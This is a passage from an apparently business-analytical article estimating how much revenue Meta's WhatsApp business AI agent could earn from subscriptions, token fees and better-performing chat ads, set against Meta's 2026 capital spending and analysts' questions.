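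Fourth-quarter messaging revenue will be harder to interpret because, since October, Meta has also charged for replies from businesses' employees and from other companies' AI. Revenue could rise sharply even if no new business adopted the agent. Meta would have to report the agent's revenue separately to make its contribution clear.

### What a million subscribers would bring in

The million businesses that used the agent in July could do so for free, so they can't be counted as paying customers. The 15 million subscriptions and trials that Meta reported in September were probably mostly for its consumer plans. If a million businesses did pay for Meta One, their payments would compare with total revenue of about $258 billion a year, at the rate of the $64.6 billion that Meta (2026) reported for the third quarter.

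| If 1 million businesses paid for | Monthly price | Yearly income | Share of Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | $14.99 | About $180 million | 0.07% |
| Advanced | $49.99 | About $600 million | 0.23% |

These figures use American prices. Many of the businesses are in countries such as India, where Essential costs less than half as much, so a million subscribers would probably bring in less. Some businesses would have subscribed for the badge alone.

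About 14 million businesses would have to subscribe to Essential at the American price for it to make up 1% of Meta's revenue. That is possible, since it is around 7% of the small businesses on WhatsApp, but it is fourteen times the number using the agent for free in July.

Token fees would add little to Meta's revenue at the current level of use. If all 10 million weekly conversations Meta counted in April had taken place on the platform and cost 16 cents each, as in Meta's example about opening hours, they would have brought in about $83 million a year. At 50 cents each, the price of its example about assembling a product, the total would have been $260 million. Both totals are too high because the platform hadn't opened yet and small businesses don't pay by the token.

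### How the income compares with Meta's AI spending

Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centres and the computers in them, rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in all of 2026. A year's income from a million Essential subscribers would cover about eleven hours of capital spending at the third-quarter 2026 rate, and a year's income from a million Advanced subscribers would cover about a day and a half.

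Free cash flow is the money that remains after a company runs its business and invests in it. After this spending, Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

The agent only has to earn more than its running costs plus a fair share of the cost of the models behind it. Meta also uses the same data centres to train its models, choose which posts and ads people see, and run Muse. Meta doesn't disclose what the agent costs to run, so a reply that sells for 4 or 5 cents could make a good profit or lose money.

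### A new source of income, or better ads?

In October, Li expressed hope that Meta's products for businesses would become a "new diversified recurring revenue stream". Judged as a revenue stream, the agent is worth what businesses pay for it, which is little so far. It could also earn Meta money indirectly by raising the value of ads that open a WhatsApp chat.

Suppose Rosa's spends $100 on such ads and gets 50 chats. If five of them end in a sale, the shop earns $75 before paying for the ads and loses $25 overall. If the agent answers the late-night chats and two more customers buy, the shop earns $105, which leaves a $5 profit and a reason to keep advertising. Other shoe shops would find their ads more profitable too and could bid more for them, so Meta would collect part of the gain.

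Even a small effect of this kind would matter more than the subscriptions. Meta's ad revenue is about $252 billion a year, so a 0.1% rise would bring in more money than a million Essential plans. Many of the extra ad sales would be to businesses that already advertise with Meta, and selling to them is cheaper than finding new customers. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that business agents were "an extension" of the company's existing relationships with advertisers.

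There is no good evidence yet that the agents increase Meta's ad revenue. Ads that open WhatsApp chats grew 60% in the third quarter of 2025, according to afaqs!'s *Meta’s Q3 results puts ad engine in focus*, but Meta had not yet opened Business AI widely even in its first test countries, so the agent can't explain that growth. The average price of a Meta ad rose 14% in the third quarter of 2026, which Meta credited to better ad performance and a stronger economy.

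Meta's prices don't fully fit the advertising explanation either. When a customer starts a chat from an ad, most other messages are free, but larger businesses still pay for the agent's tokens. If Meta wanted the agent mainly to make ads work better, it would make sense to make the agent's replies in those chats free too.

That may change. Zuckerberg said in July he expected more of these products to work like Meta's ads, "where businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them". Rosa's would then pay when the agent sold a pair of boots rather than when it answered a question.

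Meta would first have to know when a sale happened. On the platform, it could see the agent place an order through the shop's software. In the app, the owner completes the purchase, possibly for cash at the counter, so Meta might never learn of it. Meta would also have to decide which sales the agent caused. If Ana had already chosen her boots and only asked for the address, a fee for "delivering" that sale would be hard to justify. Movida's bookings raise the same problem, but here the shop's bill would depend on how Meta resolved it.

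### What analysts expected

Analysts were asking how Meta would earn money from agents before the London launch. On the April call, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked about the opportunity among consumers and businesses. According to Belcourt, Li replied that Business AI was free for most businesses and that Meta would work towards a longer-term way of charging.

In June, some analysts saw Meta's new subscriptions as an attempt to earn back part of its AI spending, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI*. Those subscriptions were for Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Meta's AI chatbot, so the analysts weren't forecasting earnings from the business agent. Their explanation of Meta's motive is plausible, but the sums above suggest that subscriptions from businesses could earn back only a small part of that spending soon.

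In July, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which of Meta's new products would grow first and show investors a measurable return. Zuckerberg didn't choose one and said he expected "meaningful growth in all of these areas". He also said Meta was not trying to maximise sales of business agents in the near term, which makes low early revenue less surprising.

Three months later, Meta's revenue was about $1.3 billion higher than analysts had forecast. The agent can't have been the main reason, because all of Meta's revenue outside advertising had grown by only about $380 million from a year earlier, while advertising had grown by almost $13 billion.

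Li told analysts that the enterprise business would "develop over multiple years" and that Meta would increase its investment as customers showed demand.
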